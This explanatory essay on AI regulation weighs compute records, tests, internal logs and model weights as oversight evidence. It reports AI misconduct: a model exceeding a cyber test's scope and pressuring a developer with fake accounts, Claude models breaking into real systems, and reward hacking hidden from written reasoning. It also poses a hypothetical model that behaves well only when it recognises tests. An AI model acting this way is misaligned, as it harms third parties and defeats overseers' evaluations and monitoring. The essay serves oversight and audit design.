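Regulators can learn almost nothing about a model's behaviour from compute totals, partly because the stages that shape it can use very little compute. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seemed to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from chosen examples of good answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to matter less. The researchers do not claim that this applies to other model families, and they say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

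Supervised fine-tuning usually takes little computation. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of the model's chip-hours. Two developers could therefore fine-tune their models on different examples and still report the same total compute to two significant figures. A milestone report might give the date fine-tuning ended, but not what the model was taught.

Tests can reveal serious misbehaviour if it's common. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, as was then their practice, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the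 intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The problem appeared in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. But if it is 21%, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem at least once in only ten runs.

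Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they realised they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same clean transcripts, so repeating the test wouldn't show which is right. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations.

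### A penalty in the wrong place

Internal records can reveal causes of bad behaviour that a tester would struggle to find. Google described one such cause in October 2026. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a program's tests so that broken code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for reward hacking, usually with another AI model.

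*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

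Someone who read the reasoning could have caught about 89% of the hacks at the start, but only about 64% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 46 hacks that the reasoning didn't mention at the end for every 11 at the start. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have reported a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the share of hacks mentioned there stayed about the same, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the drop.

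The mistake would have barely changed the compute total, and a regulator couldn't have found it by looking at the model's finished answers. The regulator would have had to ask whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. This yes-or-no question would take a developer little more effort to answer than a question about compute, and the answer would help a regulator judge how far to trust the model's written reasoning. But a developer that hadn't noticed such a mistake would honestly answer no, so somebody also has to read the training code and logs to catch it.

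### Two models with the same compute record

Imagine that a company trains two models one after the other on the same cluster. Each takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and 60 days. Model A does something its users didn't authorise in 0.5% of long tasks, whether or not it's in a test. Model B does so in 5% of real tasks, but it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Here is what different kinds of evidence would show, with invented numbers throughout:

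| Evidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total, run length and cluster | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 days, same site | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 days, same site |
| Failures in 1,000 ordinary tests | 5 | 5 |
| Failures in 1,000 more realistic tests, half of which B recognises | 5 | 25 |
| Failures caught in 10,000 real tasks, by a monitor that notices half of them | 25 | 250 |
| Chance that a detector of test awareness flags the model | 10% | 80% |

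Neither the compute record nor the ordinary tests can distinguish the models. Model B is ten times as likely to misbehave, but it misbehaves in only a tenth of the tests, so the two effects cancel. Running 100,000 ordinary tests instead of 1,000 would only make the false result more precise.

More realistic tests separate the models clearly, since 25 failures against 5 is very unlikely to be chance. In practice, testers don't know how many of their tests a model recognises. They might look in the model's written reasoning for comments about being tested, but after a training mistake like Google's, a model might stop writing such comments even when it recognises a test. Testers need the training records to judge how far they can rely on the absence of these comments.

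Logs of real use are the strongest evidence in the table because they record the behaviour that the regulator cares about. But they exist only once people are using the model, when it may already have caused harm. Model B might also behave better if there are signs that a monitor is reading its work.

An examiner who has a model's weights can use interpretability methods, which try to work out what the activity inside a network represents. The examiner might find a pattern that appears when the model treats its situation as a test, suppress that pattern, and run the tests again. If model B's failures jumped from 5 to 40, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the tests. The examiner would have to do the same to model A, because suppressing part of a network's activity can make any model behave strangely.

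If one model in ten is like B, then among 100 models the detector in the last row of the table would flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 47% chance of being bad, which is high enough to justify more tests but much too low to block a release. The detector would also miss two of the ten bad models.

A real detector might do worse. Even developers aren't sure how often their models recognise tests, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that its models may do so more often than it believes. A regulator's examiners, with a few weeks of access to an unfamiliar model, would probably be less sure. They could use a model's internals to decide where to test more thoroughly, but shouldn't rely on them alone to declare a model safe.

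### Whether the developer's account is true

Compute figures are unusual in that other companies hold independent evidence about them. A regulator could check a developer's reported chip-hours against its cloud provider's bills, for example. No outsider has a similar record of what a developer's safety tests found or what its agents did on a given day. But outside records confirm only the size and timing of the work, and a company could report every chip-hour correctly while giving a misleading account of its safeguards.

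A regulator can use tests to check a developer's claims about the model itself. If a company says its model refuses 99% of requests for help with malware, the regulator can send the model 1,000 such requests and count the refusals. With access to the weights, the regulator can use a hash to confirm that the company is selling the same model it submitted for testing. It can also count the parameters to check that input to the compute calculation, although the amount of training data isn't visible in the weights.

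For most other claims, a regulator needs internal records. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic had said. They thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards.

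Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but didn't change their overall conclusion about risk. This would matter to a regulator because if low risk depends on limited abilities rather than on safeguards, it may not last beyond the next model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of the report, so they still relied on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. They also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

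Even an honest company may not know everything that happens on its own machines. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

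That set was incomplete. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found more tests with internet access and a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

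One person would need about 85 working years to read 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each, so a regulator would also have to rely on AI for a search like this. The regulator should test how well the search works. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. An inspector could test the search better by planting 100 realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

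To judge how well a company guards its model, an inspector needs access logs, records of past security tests and a tour of the building, because prompting the model or examining its weights doesn't show this.

### What auditors have been allowed to see

In early 2024, outside testers of leading models could usually do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this wasn't enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and may easily miss a rare failure. If the product combines a model with a filter, the auditor can't tell which of them stopped a harmful answer. An auditor who does find a failure can't see what caused it.

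An auditor who has the weights can use a computer to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a bad answer, rather than guessing which prompts will cause trouble. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see code, documents, training data and internal test results as well. They suggested that companies could prevent leaks by letting auditors work through secure systems or on company premises.

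Their argument was mainly about examining models. Two years later, Casper co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage and colleagues asked for access to the whole company. They argue that even rigorous tests of a model are not enough on their own, because harm can also come from the company's hardware and how it makes decisions. Their auditors would see training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and would interview staff.

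They define four levels of assurance. They recommended level 1, the best existing practice in January 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. So a regulator in 2026 could make deception harder by demanding more records, but couldn't rule it out even with full access.

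Auditors' access did improve that autumn. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, the company announced a different arrangement. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. They also have company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

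This access is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted, and in some ways goes further, but it is voluntary and involves six people at one company. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much narrower access at OpenAI.

An Illinois law signed on 6 July requires leading developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). New York dropped a similar requirement during negotiations. The Illinois auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. If the framework doesn't cover penalties on written reasoning, an auditor could approve the company without asking about them.

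### Records after an incident

After an incident, investigators can examine only what the company has kept. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report certain safety incidents. Illinois gives them 72 hours to tell its emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. But LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

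A company could therefore report on time and still lose the evidence. Suppose its systems delete agents' transcripts after 30 days. It reports an incident on the third day, but the Attorney General's office takes five weeks to read the report and ask for the transcripts. By then its systems will have deleted them, and the company may not have broken any rule about incident reports.

Records may need to be kept for months. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, nobody could have found the incident from them. California already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but those documents don't record what a model did on a particular day.

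Investigators need some records that were made before anything went wrong. A talk abstract published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists logs of prompts and a baseline of the model's normal behaviour, so that investigators can tell what changed. It also recommends an inventory of models, training data and the tools that agents can use. Investigators of a case like the visa applications would probably also want the exact version of the weights and the settings that gave the model internet access.

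Compute logs can serve as an index to this material. They might show that a job ran on 40 machines from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m., who started it, and which model it used. The log wouldn't show what the model did during those hours, but an investigator could use it to ask for that job's transcripts instead of searching millions.

Federal measures might fill part of the gap. Hoefer reports that the White House's SI Force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. In the same week, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Shumaker's *Client Alert*.

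A retention rule would conflict with agreements not to store some business customers' prompts. Lawmakers could avoid most of that conflict by applying the rule first to tests and internal use. The visa applications, the Mythos 5 case and Anthropic's four break-ins all happened during testing, where there was no customer's privacy to protect. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, because 481 million transcripts at 100 kilobytes each would take up about 48 terabytes, which is very little for a company with a data centre of AI chips.

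### The five questions side by side

In this table, "tests" includes both the developer's own results and what a regulator learns by querying the model.

| Question | Compute and run metadata | Tests | Internal records | Weights and internals | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models and companies to watch | Best source before training, but misses efficient and distilled models | Find capable small models after release | Reveal unreleased models and teacher models | Reveal fine-tuned copies | Developers nobody has heard of |
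| When to look | Best source | A jump in scores is a reason to return | Correct the reported dates | Show that a model has changed | Sudden changes and accidents between milestones |
| What a model can do | Rough expectation, useful for spotting odd scores | Direct evidence, but only of a minimum | Show ability in real work | Raise the minimum through fine-tuning | The maximum |
| How it behaves | Almost nothing | Reveal common misbehaviour, unless the model recognises the test | Best source, covering real use and training mistakes | Clues to test awareness, but not proof | Whether good behaviour depends on being watched |
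| Whether the developer's account is true and its security adequate | Size, timing and place of the work, which outside records can confirm | Check claims about the model, but not security | Best source, if the company kept them | Confirm which model is in use, but not how well it is guarded | Whether the company is deceiving its auditors |
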